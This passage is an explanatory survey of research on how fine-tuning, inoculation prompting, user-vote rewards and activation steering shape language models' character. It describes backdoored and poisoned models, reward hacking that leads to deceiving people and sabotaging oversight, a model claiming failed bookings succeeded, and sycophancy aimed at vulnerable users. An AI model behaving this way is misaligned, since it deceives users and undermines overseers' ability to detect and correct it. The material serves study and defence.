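The insecure-code model acquired its character by accident, but developers also shape a model's character deliberately, for example by training it to share a user's values so that its answers suit that person. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, tested whether this is safe. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which describes people by how important they consider ten values, including power, security, pleasure and the welfare of those close to them.

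The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on each of 154 value profiles. Fourteen profiles were artificial extremes, such as someone who cares only about power. The other 140 came from real respondents to the European Social Survey. Each model learned to produce arguments that fit its profile and then to say how far it agreed with statements about values. The value-trained models did worst on a standard test in which models complete the beginnings of toxic sentences.

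| Training | Probability of toxic text |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original Llama 2 | 17.0% |
| General instructions (two datasets) | 4.9% and 5.9% |
| Correcting grammar | 5.2% |
| Summarising dialogues | 17.6% |
| None, but with values described in the prompt | 17.7% |
| Value profiles (average of 154 models) | 30.9% |

The training text wasn't itself abusive; an automatic classifier rated only five of its more than 8,000 arguments as possibly toxic. Choi and colleagues conclude the models were acting on the values they had learned. Different values went with different kinds of harm, in ways that resemble findings about people. In one study they cite, people were more accepting of violence if they valued power and stimulation, and less accepting if they valued security and tolerance. Telling a model to disregard the risky values made it safer, even without an instruction to be safe.

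The average probably overstates the risk for a typical user. The researchers picked the 140 real people because their answers were closest to the 14 extremes, so most of them had unusually lopsided values. Llama 2 is also an old, small model. Still, a personalised assistant could cause harm, particularly to other people, because it represents its user's values accurately.

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 15 values, from empathy and honesty to deception. They used existing pairs of answers, only one of which expressed the value, and taught the model to prefer that one. Training on positive values made the models more likely to handle unsafe requests well. But teaching one value also increased others, sometimes including contrasting ones, and every value made the models more validating and sycophantic.

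The disagreement with Choi and colleagues about safety is partly about definitions, since empathy in an answer is a way of speaking to the user, while power in Schwartz's theory is something a person wants. The method may also have caused some of the side effects. When the original raters had preferred the answer without the value being trained, Arora and colleagues reversed the pair, as they did for 53% of the empathy examples, so the model learned from answers that people or other models had judged worse. Even so, a developer who trains for honesty and checks only honesty could miss a rise in flattery.

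### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

The control in which users asked for insecure code suggests a remedy called inoculation prompting. The developer adds an instruction to the training examples that explicitly requests the unwanted behaviour, such as "write code with security flaws", and removes it before anyone uses the model. The bad answers then look like obedience rather than evidence of a malicious character. Schreiber and Goldstein report that in work by Tan and colleagues (2025) the method reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%. It takes little effort and works even when the developer can't identify the individual bad examples.

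The model still learns the behaviour, however, and may associate it with the instruction. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines models whose training led them to identify as Adolf Hitler. During training, the researchers added an instruction to answer personal questions as a well-known person from the 20th century might. When tested without the instruction, none of the resulting models identified as Hitler, and only 2% of their answers were misaligned, compared with 11% for models trained without inoculation. When the instruction was restored, they identified as Hitler 90% of the time. Some other prompts raised the share of misaligned answers to 13%, above the rate in models trained without inoculation.

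A different inoculation instruction reduced misalignment only from 11% to 6%. Some apparently benign system prompts then raised it again, including one that told the model to be a helpful, honest and harmless character. An operator could easily write a prompt like that in good faith.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt revives the unwanted behaviour more strongly when it produces numbers inside the model close to those the inoculation instruction produces. Similar wording alone predicted this less well. A developer with access to the model's internals could compare these numbers to choose which prompts to test.

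*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried to keep the association narrow by using an invented word that no user would type. But ordinary English synonyms for the word often brought the misbehaviour back, as did instructions that negated it. Teaching a model to obey bad instructions can also make it more willing to misbehave when asked. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment, in a setting without emergent misalignment, in which inoculation had this effect on two of six models.

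### Accidents and attacks

A business could cause emergent misalignment by fine-tuning a model on its own unchecked records, though in tests by Wang and colleagues this took a lot of bad data. With 6,000 examples in total, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. Most companies would notice that many errors, although wrong advice can look sensible to everyone but a specialist. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the usual test still showed no misalignment. A developer with access to the model's internals could use this increase as an early warning, but a customer who fine-tunes through an online service usually lacks that access.

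Developers can also change a model's character when they reward it for results. If a model finds a way to cheat on coding tasks and gets a high score, training reinforces the cheating. When Wang and colleagues studied this on real coding tasks, the model deceived people more often and sabotaged oversight, though it didn't become broadly malicious. The problem may become more common as models take on work that people can't easily check.

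Deliberate misuse takes little skill. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) calls the effect an easy path for bad actors, though it adds that a model can be realigned quickly in several ways. Those methods help only if whoever controls the model wants to use them. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it on bad advice and offer it to the public as a friendly assistant. A customer of a fine-tuning service can attempt the same, and Wang and colleagues warn that incorrect examples that look innocent may get past filters for malicious ones.

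An attacker can also hide the result behind a backdoor. Evans and his colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. The model also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, but only when the trigger was present. Much of such a training set can be good examples, so someone who inspects a sample may find nothing wrong.

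## Training on user approval: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A model's character can also change for the worse without malicious training examples. In April 2025, OpenAI unintentionally made ChatGPT flatter its users, partly by rewarding the kinds of answers that users had liked. It released the new version after people responded well to it in tests.

### Four days in April

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to an earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,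 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of stored memory about users and a new reward signal. In the last stage of post-training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several such signals, some of which concern correctness or safety. The new signal used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

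*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes the update's sycophancy to the feedback buttons. OpenAI's first statement partly supports this, since the company admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI was more cautious in its second statement, saying that the buttons had probably amplified the problem and that the other changes may have contributed too. Neither statement reports an experiment that separates the causes.

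Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests the company used to approve launches measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results than to the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

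The A/B test was a weak check on this fault because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same feedback that the new reward signal used. A model trained to get thumbs-up votes would tend to do well on the test whether or not it had become more useful.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch, even when metrics look good. It also said it would give testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates. It hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

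### How approval can outweigh accuracy

Many reward models learn from comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same request, A and B, and picks one. The reward model gives each answer a score, *r*, and a standard formula turns the difference into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B))

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). This is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the scores are the same. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce −ln P for the choices people actually made, the same kind of error that pretraining uses for words.

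If 70% of raters pick a flattering answer over an accurate one, the best-fitting scores put the flattering answer ahead by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The reward model learns which answer people chose but not why. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in their human evaluators, so that answers look better without being better.

A thumbs-up applies to one answer, so it isn't a comparison. A developer could use such votes to predict how likely users are to approve of an answer and add the prediction to the other scores. OpenAI's statements don't give its formula or weights, but an invented example shows what can go wrong. A user plans to leave her job and sell candles for less than they cost to make. The accurate answer points out the loss, and the flattering one calls her a born entrepreneur. The main signal gives them 2.0 and 0.5, while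 the approval signal gives them 0.2 and 2.2. The total is

*r* = main score + *w* × approval score

where *w* is the weight the developer puts on approval.

| Weight on approval, *w* | Accurate answer | Flattering answer | P(accurate preferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 38% |

The flattering answer outscores the accurate one when *w* passes 0.75. The main signal favours the accurate answer by 1.5 points at every weight, but at the highest weight this lead is too small to keep it ahead. Training then makes flattering answers more likely. If the persona selection model is right, training also strengthens a flattering character that shows up on other subjects.

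### Why a vote is a poor measure of what someone wants

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why users approve of answers that harm them or others. People enjoy having their views confirmed. They rate answers before the consequences arrive, so the candle-maker may press thumbs-up months before she runs out of money. They often can't see what the system did. And some users give dishonest ratings to change the model.

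Only the first reason involves vanity. A level-headed traveller will approve of a message saying that her flight is booked even if the booking failed, because she has no way of knowing, so more thoughtful voters wouldn't solve that problem.

Williams and colleagues tested the effects of training on such votes. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training, and used other language models to play the users and cast the votes. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the votes. In one setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and within a few rounds the model learned to claim that the tool had worked. In another, users wanted encouragement to take drugs or commit violence, and the model learned to give it, also within a few rounds.

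The researchers then made most of the simulated therapy users sensible, with only 2% rewarding harmful encouragement. The background descriptions of that 2% suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Training on votes taught it to exploit its picture of each user. This resembles the "router" that Marks and colleagues describe, which switches between characters to suit the user.

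Such a fault is hard to find. With 2% of users susceptible, a tester who sampled 50 users at random would have a 36% chance of meeting no susceptible ones (0.98⁵⁰). Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. When asked to write out its reasoning, a similar model trained with 10% of users susceptible nearly always justified harmful answers by appealing to the user's wellbeing. Someone reading that reasoning for signs of ill will would have found few, though written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches an answer.

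The remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the safety tests. When the researchers had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training, the booking model stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

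No real people took part in this experiment, and the researchers designed the susceptible users to reward harm. The experiment shows how training can respond to such votes, but not how many real people would vote that way. The models were also small and dated from 2024, though the problem appeared in a second family of models with up to 27 billion parameters.

### Do people prefer to be flattered?

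Research on real users has since filled part of this gap. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants rated a sycophantic chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality than those of a chatbot that didn't automatically take their side. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

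Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people talk to three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. Of these participants, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic chatbot. They tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say its advice was objective. OpenAI's first statement after the incident promised users a choice of personalities, which would let those who prefer a sycophantic chatbot select one.

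Other results suggest that users' taste for sycophancy has a limit. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and had about 400 people use it, half to discuss policy and half to get feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the version told to put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary version, but they did not rate the versions told to be more sycophantic significantly higher than the ordinary one. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), participants found a chatbot less useful and less enjoyable when the researchers made it more sycophantic than usual.

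These findings are compatible if ordinary chatbots already flatter users about as much as users want, which Conlon and Schwardmann suggest may be true. In that case, an approval signal would not increase sycophancy without limit, but it would work against a developer who tried to reduce it, because users would rate the more honest version lower. In the survey of public expectations that Naveed and Fain cite, people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI, so they may reward different things in a conversation than they ask for on reflection.

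### Effects on judgement

To study quarrels, Cheng and colleagues first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models responded in 51% of cases that the poster was not in the wrong.

In the first experiment, 804 people read about a quarrel of this kind and imagined themselves as the person at fault. Those who then read a sycophantic answer rated themselves 62% more in the right than those who read a critical one, and were 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those who talked to the sycophantic version felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. The sycophantic chatbot also mentioned the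 other person less often, which may be part of the reason.

A chatbot can confirm a mistake without flattering the user. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), 557 people tried to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but a natural guess is "even numbers that go up by two". After each guess, a chatbot gave another example. Batista and Griffiths argue that if the chatbot picks examples to fit the guess, it can mislead even a perfectly rational person, meaning one who updates by Bayes' rule.

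Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 possible examples fit the narrow guess and 100 fit the true rule, and that the person thinks each equally likely to be right. The chatbot offers 8, 10, 12. If the person assumes it was picked at random, this example has a probability of 1/10 under the guess and 1/100 under the true rule, so their confidence in the guess rises from 50% to 91%. A second such example raises it to 99%. But the chatbot chose the examples because they fit the guess, so they are no evidence for it. If it had picked at random from the 100, each example would have had a 90% chance of disproving the guess.

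| How the chatbot chose examples | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% |
| No instruction on examples, but told to praise the user | 11.8% |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% |
| No special instructions (GPT-5.1) | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot raised people's confidence about as much as the explicitly sycophantic versions did. It also did no better than the version told to praise the user, so removing compliments alone would probably not have helped. The effect depended on which examples the chatbot showed. The result comes from one number puzzle, in which the user relied entirely on the chatbot for evidence.

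Conlon and Schwardmann found, more reassuringly, that people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot ended up further from their initial leanings than people who decided alone. They gave 1,500 participants decisions from a set of 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting share prices and dividing a sum with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to the chatbot before deciding. The chatbot made 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it, yet its use moved choices closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Accuracy on tasks with a correct answer improved slightly. Of 249 researchers surveyed beforehand, 82.3% had expected the chatbot to push people further the way they were leaning.

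The sycophantic chatbot still gave people facts and objections they hadn't thought of, and this apparently outweighed its bias. When the researchers made it more sycophantic, the benefit shrank, but people's choices were still no more extreme than without a chatbot.

Much of the apparent conflict with Cheng and colleagues comes from the choice of comparison. Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic advice with more critical advice, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no advice. A sycophantic chatbot can be less helpful than an honest one but still better than none. The tasks also differ, and people usually have more pride at stake in a quarrel with a friend than in a share-price forecast. Agreement also doesn't always change the outcome. In the studies by Naveed and Fain, the chatbot's instructions made no significant difference to how often people changed their opinions or to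 the quality of their finished emails.

### Effects on relationships and reliance

Most of these experiments involve a single session, but people who confide in a chatbot may do so for months. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Every other day, three groups discussed a personal matter, such as a relationship or a career decision, with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot. A fourth group used no chatbot.

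By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. Their preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than that of people with the neutral chatbot. They were also less satisfied with their real social interactions, scoring 5.51 against 5.70, although they spent no less time with other people. Statistical analysis linked their lower satisfaction to how close the chatbot came to making them feel as understood as the people in their lives did.

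A difference of 0.19 points is small, and the researchers had preregistered this measure only as exploratory. Still, the difference appeared after three weeks with a chatbot that kept no memory of earlier conversations. Products with memory might have a stronger effect, since OpenAI said that memory had sometimes made sycophancy worse. A separate experiment may help explain how reliance could grow. After one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend or relative understand them, and felt less need to discuss the matter with anyone else.

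### Lawsuits over suicides and delusions

The most serious claims about agreeable chatbots have come from lawsuits by families and users. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old from California who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that GPT-4o validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In November, OpenAI denied causing his death and said that Adam had bypassed its safeguards and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. He died two weeks before the April update, so the case concerns an earlier version of GPT-4o than the one OpenAI withdrew.

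Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in California in November 2025, four over suicides and three over delusions or other mental health crises. The plaintiffs allege that the company released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support.

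By the end of 2025, no court had found that a chatbot caused any of these deaths or delusions. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of an earlier case about a fourteen-year-old who used the companion service Character.AI proceed. For that ruling, the judge had to assume that the allegations were true. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case in January 2026, which left the facts undecided.

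The controlled studies can't settle these cases either. Cheng and colleagues chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing participants, and nobody could ethically test whether a flattering chatbot makes a suicidal person more likely to die. The experiments make it plausible that a chatbot can strengthen a mistaken belief, but a court has to decide what happened to one person, who may have had many other troubles.

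### How newer models score

Models released since the incident still tend to agree with their users. Naveed and Fain measured how often GPT-5.4-mini agreed with a user's stated view, and how accurate it stayed when a user repeatedly pressed it to accept a wrong answer.

| Instructions to GPT-5.4-mini | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
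| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Put agreement first | 89.5% | 8.7% |

The instruction to put accuracy first raised accuracy under pressure by 22 points without retraining, but participants found the resulting version the least respectful and least satisfying. GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, so these figures may not apply to the strongest models.

Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. The average model was about as sycophantic as the one in their experiment, and newer models were not clearly more sycophantic than older ones. This is evidence against the fear that competition for users must make chatbots steadily more flattering, although the test covered only the first reply in each conversation.

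### Votes cast to mislead

OpenAI's users weren't trying to corrupt ChatGPT, but a malicious user could try to do so by voting on its answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a dishonest user who could only send prompts and vote on the answers. This user got the model to sometimes make a false statement, and approved the statement whenever it appeared. After training on these votes, the model was more likely to make the same false claim to everyone.

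In their main tests, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 votes, 10% of which were dishonest. After training, the model picked a false statement about an invented animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5% before. For fake financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 80.7%. As in the pretraining attacks that Souly and colleagues studied, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. A hundred dishonest votes still produced a 73% success rate when mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones.

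The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words, as chatbots usually do. At the usual doses, it reverted to what it had learned in pretraining and didn't repeat the false facts. Even when half of 10,000 votes were dishonest, only 16% of its answers contained the falsehood. Insecure code was easier to plant, and appeared in 60% of open-ended answers at the usual dose. Hillel and colleagues suggest that votes can more easily strengthen something a model already tends to do than overturn what it has learned.

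The researchers tested only small open models, and companies may have safeguards that outsiders can't examine. A developer could limit how many votes it counts from one account, although an attacker could open more accounts. The researchers checked for side effects with a short test of general knowledge, on which the poisoned models did about as well as before. Such a test wouldn't detect the broad change of character that can follow fine-tuning on insecure code, so it remains unclear whether dishonest votes could cause a similar change.

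## Changing the model's internal picture of its user or itself

Planted documents, fine-tuning examples and users' votes all work through training, which changes a model's weights. Someone who runs a model on their own computers can more quickly find the direction in the model's internal numbers that represents a property of the user or the Assistant, and shift the numbers along it while the model writes an answer. Most people who do this are researchers trying to understand models or make them safer, but people could also use it for other purposes.

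### A dashboard for a chatbot's guesses

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read a chatbot's estimates of its user's age, gender, education and economic status. The chatbot was LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model that is now long out of date. The probe for economic status was right 97% of the time, according to slides from a talk by Viegas (2024), a member of the team.

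The researchers then changed the chatbot's estimate of the user without changing the user's words. When a user asked how to get to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set its estimate of the user's economic status to low, it said no direct flights were available. A user who saw only the second answer would have no reason to suspect that a guess about their income had affected it.

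The team also built a dashboard that showed the estimates beside the conversation and let users change them. The nineteen people who tried it liked seeing the estimates, which helped them notice biased answers and feel more in control. But the estimates were less accurate for women than for men.

The 97% also came from easier material than real conversations, where most people give less obvious clues about who they are. The probes learned from conversations written by another language model, which, as *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) points out, conveyed who the user was mostly through stereotypes.

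### Adding a direction to the model's numbers

Activation steering adds a multiple of a direction to the model's internal numbers at one or more layers:

**h**′ = **h** + α**v**

Here **h** is the list of numbers the model computed, **v** is the direction, and α sets how far to move along it. A negative α moves the other way.

Researchers usually get **v** by averaging the model's internal numbers over each of two contrasting sets of examples, then subtracting one average from the other, as in the experiment on moral goodness and grammar. For economic status, the two sets could be conversations with rich users and with poor users. Chen and colleagues instead used a probe's weightings as the direction.

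Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average is (1.0, 0.2, 0.5) for rich users and (0.2, 0.8, 0.5) for poor ones. Subtracting the first from the second gives **v** = (−0.8, 0.6, 0), which has length 1. The score **v** · **h** is −0.68 for the average rich user and 0.32 for the average poor one. A new user's question about hotels produces **h** = (0.9, 0.3, 0.7).

| α | **h**′ | Score |
|---|---|---|
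| 0 | (0.9, 0.3, 0.7) | −0.54 |
| 1 | (0.1, 0.9, 0.7) | 0.46 |
| 10 | (−7.1, 6.3, 0.7) | 9.46 |

With α = 1, the model's picture of the user changes from rich to poor. With α = 10, the score is far outside the range that real conversations produce, so the model's later layers receive numbers unlike any they received in training. The third number, which might hold the subject of the question, hasn't changed, but the other two now dwarf it. Neplenbroek and colleagues saw the result in real models. As they increased the strength, answers mentioned the user's demographic group more and more, until they contained only the group's name.

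A travel company running an open model could use a moderate α to make the model represent every customer as rich, in the hope of selling pricier hotels. The system prompt would contain no trace of this, and the customers' messages would be unchanged.

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A high probe score doesn't prove that the model uses the information. Viegas raised a related doubt about her own team's work. If a user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce", the probe classifies the user as wealthy, but it may have detected only that the text mentions something expensive. The chatbot might recommend a grand hotel without estimating the user's wealth, because "Rolls-Royce" and "grand hotel" tend to appear together in text.

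Steering helps answer this question because it doesn't change the user's words. But it needs a control, because any disturbance to the model might change its answer. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared several steering directions of the same size in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The researchers first asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user after a conversation, such as the user's gender or education. They then trained a small add-on to compress the model's internal numbers into a list of 128 numbers. A second copy of the model received this list but not the conversation, and had to give the same answers about the user, so the list had to contain whatever the model needed to answer such questions. The answers didn't have to be true of the real user, because the researchers wanted to know what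 the model had inferred.

Probes could read the user's traits almost as well from the short list as from the full set. But when the researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B with a direction computed from the full set, the model's answer about the user changed only 21% of the time, not much more than the 13% for a random direction. A direction computed from the short list changed it 78% of the time. Evidently, information can be easy to read along a direction that has little influence on the model. Chen and colleagues had found something similar with the dashboard, where the probes that read the user's traits best were worse at changing the chatbot's answers.

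The 78% shows that the short list affects what the model would answer about the user, which is what the add-on was trained for. Holmov and colleagues don't report how often the estimate changes ordinary advice. They give only examples, such as a model that suggested cheaper travel after they lowered its estimate of the user's income from middle to low.

The dashboard team's follow-up, *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to answering the question. It uses causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through a suspected intermediate step from the rest. It measures how much clues about a user shift the model's internal estimate of that user, and then how much that shift changes the output. Suppose that mentioning a Rolls-Royce raises the chance of a luxury recommendation from 10% to 50%. If leaving out the car and shifting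 only the internal estimate, by as much as the mention did, raises the chance to 40%, then 30 of the 40 percentage points can pass through the estimate. The other 10 would have to come from the words by some other route.

These percentages are invented, but the team reports that the estimate played a causal role in every model it tested. The team also calls the analysis delicate, because rich and poor users may differ in what they ask as well as in how the model sees them. The tests therefore answer the objection for some traits in some open models, but a new probe still needs its own test.

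### Guesses based on hobbies and food

When a model's estimates of a user's traits affect its answers, the source of those estimates matters. Neplenbroek and colleagues built 14,000 artificial conversations with three open models, in which a user asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or being teased by friends. Some conversations mentioned only neutral things, such as bread, and others included things stereotypically associated with one group, such as miso soup.

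When users hadn't described themselves, a probe on Gemma 2 9B classified them as Asian in 98.8% of conversations about stereotypically Asian topics and in 7.4% of neutral ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from zero to 24.6% by the end of the conversation. The probe might be detecting the topic rather than a belief about the user, but some of the models' answers changed too. After one such conversation, when asked for a story about the user at a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

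Asking the chatbot directly would rarely have exposed the assumption. When the simulated users asked "What is my race?" or a similar question, the models named the stereotyped group no more than 2% of the time.

Users who stated their identity at the start were better protected, but not completely. Probes indicated that Llama still assigned them the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time when they talked about interests associated with another gender. In Gemma, the stereotype often overrode the user's stated identity. A man who mentions that he designs clothes may therefore get answers meant for a woman, even though nobody tried to mislead the model.

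Steering the models towards the stated identity largely corrected this, but it worked much less well for people who had said nothing about themselves. Steering towards "no information" made the models mention the stereotyped group even more often when answering indirect questions. It seems that developers can't simply remove a guess, even when they know which trait the model is guessing.

### Worse answers for some users

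There is some evidence that models give some groups of users worse answers than others, which is more serious than a wrong guess about someone's favourite music. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite earlier findings that chatbots gave longer and more detailed answers to users they took to be men, and that neighbourhood and college recommendations matched Black users' actual choices less closely than white users'. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) warned that models could distribute reliable information unequally, and found that their answers sometimes condescended to marginalised groups or mocked their way of speaking. It did not measure the effects on real users.

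More recently, *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) examined how models respond to people who write English less fluently. The study used about 174,000 real requests for writing help to produce 190,911 versions at different levels of fluency. Across 34 open models, answer quality differed substantially between the least and most fluent versions. The models imitated a request's vocabulary and rhetorical style but not its spelling mistakes.

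A model may also give a user a worse answer because it imitates the style of the text in front of it, whoever wrote it, without inferring anything about the user. Correcting the model's estimate of the user would not fix this, so imitation needs a different remedy.

Missing knowledge is another possible cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture correctly but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. An Ethiopian user would get poor answers to questions about Ethiopian culture even if the model had no information about where the user lived.

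Holmov and colleagues also cite Zhong and colleagues, who found that frontier models, the most advanced available, change their behaviour depending on who they infer the user is, and rarely mention it. This suggests that the dashboard's findings aren't limited to an old open model. But a change in behaviour can be helpful, as when a child asks how vaccines work. To show that an internal estimate of the user makes answers worse, researchers would have to keep the request fixed, change only the estimate, and have people grade the answers without knowing which estimate produced each one. Outsiders can't do this with most commercial models because they can't access the models' internal numbers.

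### Directions for character traits

A model's internal activations also represent the character it is playing. Templeton and colleagues (2024), as described by Marks and colleagues, studied features that activate on ordinary text about sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic people. Adding one of these features while the model ran made the Assistant show the corresponding trait, so the model apparently uses the same representation for flattery by a character in a novel and for its own.

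In 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced persona vectors, a way to produce such directions from a written description of a trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the process is automatic and ends in the same subtraction of averages as before, this time between answers that differ in the trait. A developer with a sycophancy vector can measure how far a conversation has moved along it, or use a negative α to reduce flattery without retraining. Developers can also use persona vectors to detect changes in a model's character caused by fine-tuning. Another team made ten vectors, one for each end of the five personality dimensions that psychologists commonly use, and found that they could add the vectors together to control several traits at once.

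Directions for traits can overlap, as those for different kinds of value do. When Holmov and colleagues steered Llama's estimate of one user trait, its answers about the other twelve traits changed 37% of the time on average. Steering character traits can also affect safety. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) report that steering for an apparently harmless trait can weaken a model's refusals, though they reduced this effect. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) finds that steering can cause misbehaviour across unrelated tasks, much as narrow fine-tuning can. A business that steers its chatbot to be warmer should therefore repeat its safety tests.

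### The assistant axis

Each persona vector represents one trait. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a single direction that shows how far a model is from its usual Assistant character. They used Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters.

Their method had four steps:

1. List 275 roles, such as consultant, jester, ghost and hive, and write five system prompts for each.
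2. Have the model answer the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gives 1,200 answers per role, and discard those that another model judges to be out of character.
3. Average the model's internal numbers over the remaining answers for each role, and do the same for answers the model gives as itself.
4. Subtract the average of all the roles from the average for the normal Assistant.

The resulting assistant axis lies close to the direction along which the roles differ most, with consultants and reviewers near one end and ghosts and bards near the other. The ordinary Assistant is almost at the far end of the consultants' side.

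Steering the models along the axis changed their behaviour. When the researchers told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it said Alibaba had developed it. After they steered it away from the Assistant, it said it had been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the Assistant made the models less likely to give harmful answers when prompted to play a dangerous character, and they usually offered a harmless alternative instead of refusing.

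The researchers also applied the axis to two models that had only been pretrained. Steering towards the Assistant end made these models more likely to write as therapists or consultants and less likely to mention a religious purpose. This supports the persona selection model's claim that post-training builds the Assistant largely from human characters already present in the base model.

### How a conversation moves the Assistant

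To measure drift, Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations for each of four subjects and recorded the average position of each answer along the axis. Coding and writing help kept the models near the Assistant end. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about whether AI is conscious moved all three models well away from it.

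The model's position depends heavily on what the user has just said, so the word "drift", which suggests a gradual slide away from a starting point, only partly fits the measurements. The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that answer had moved from the previous one. In one conversation that began with a role-play prompt, practical questions brought Qwen back to its usual range.

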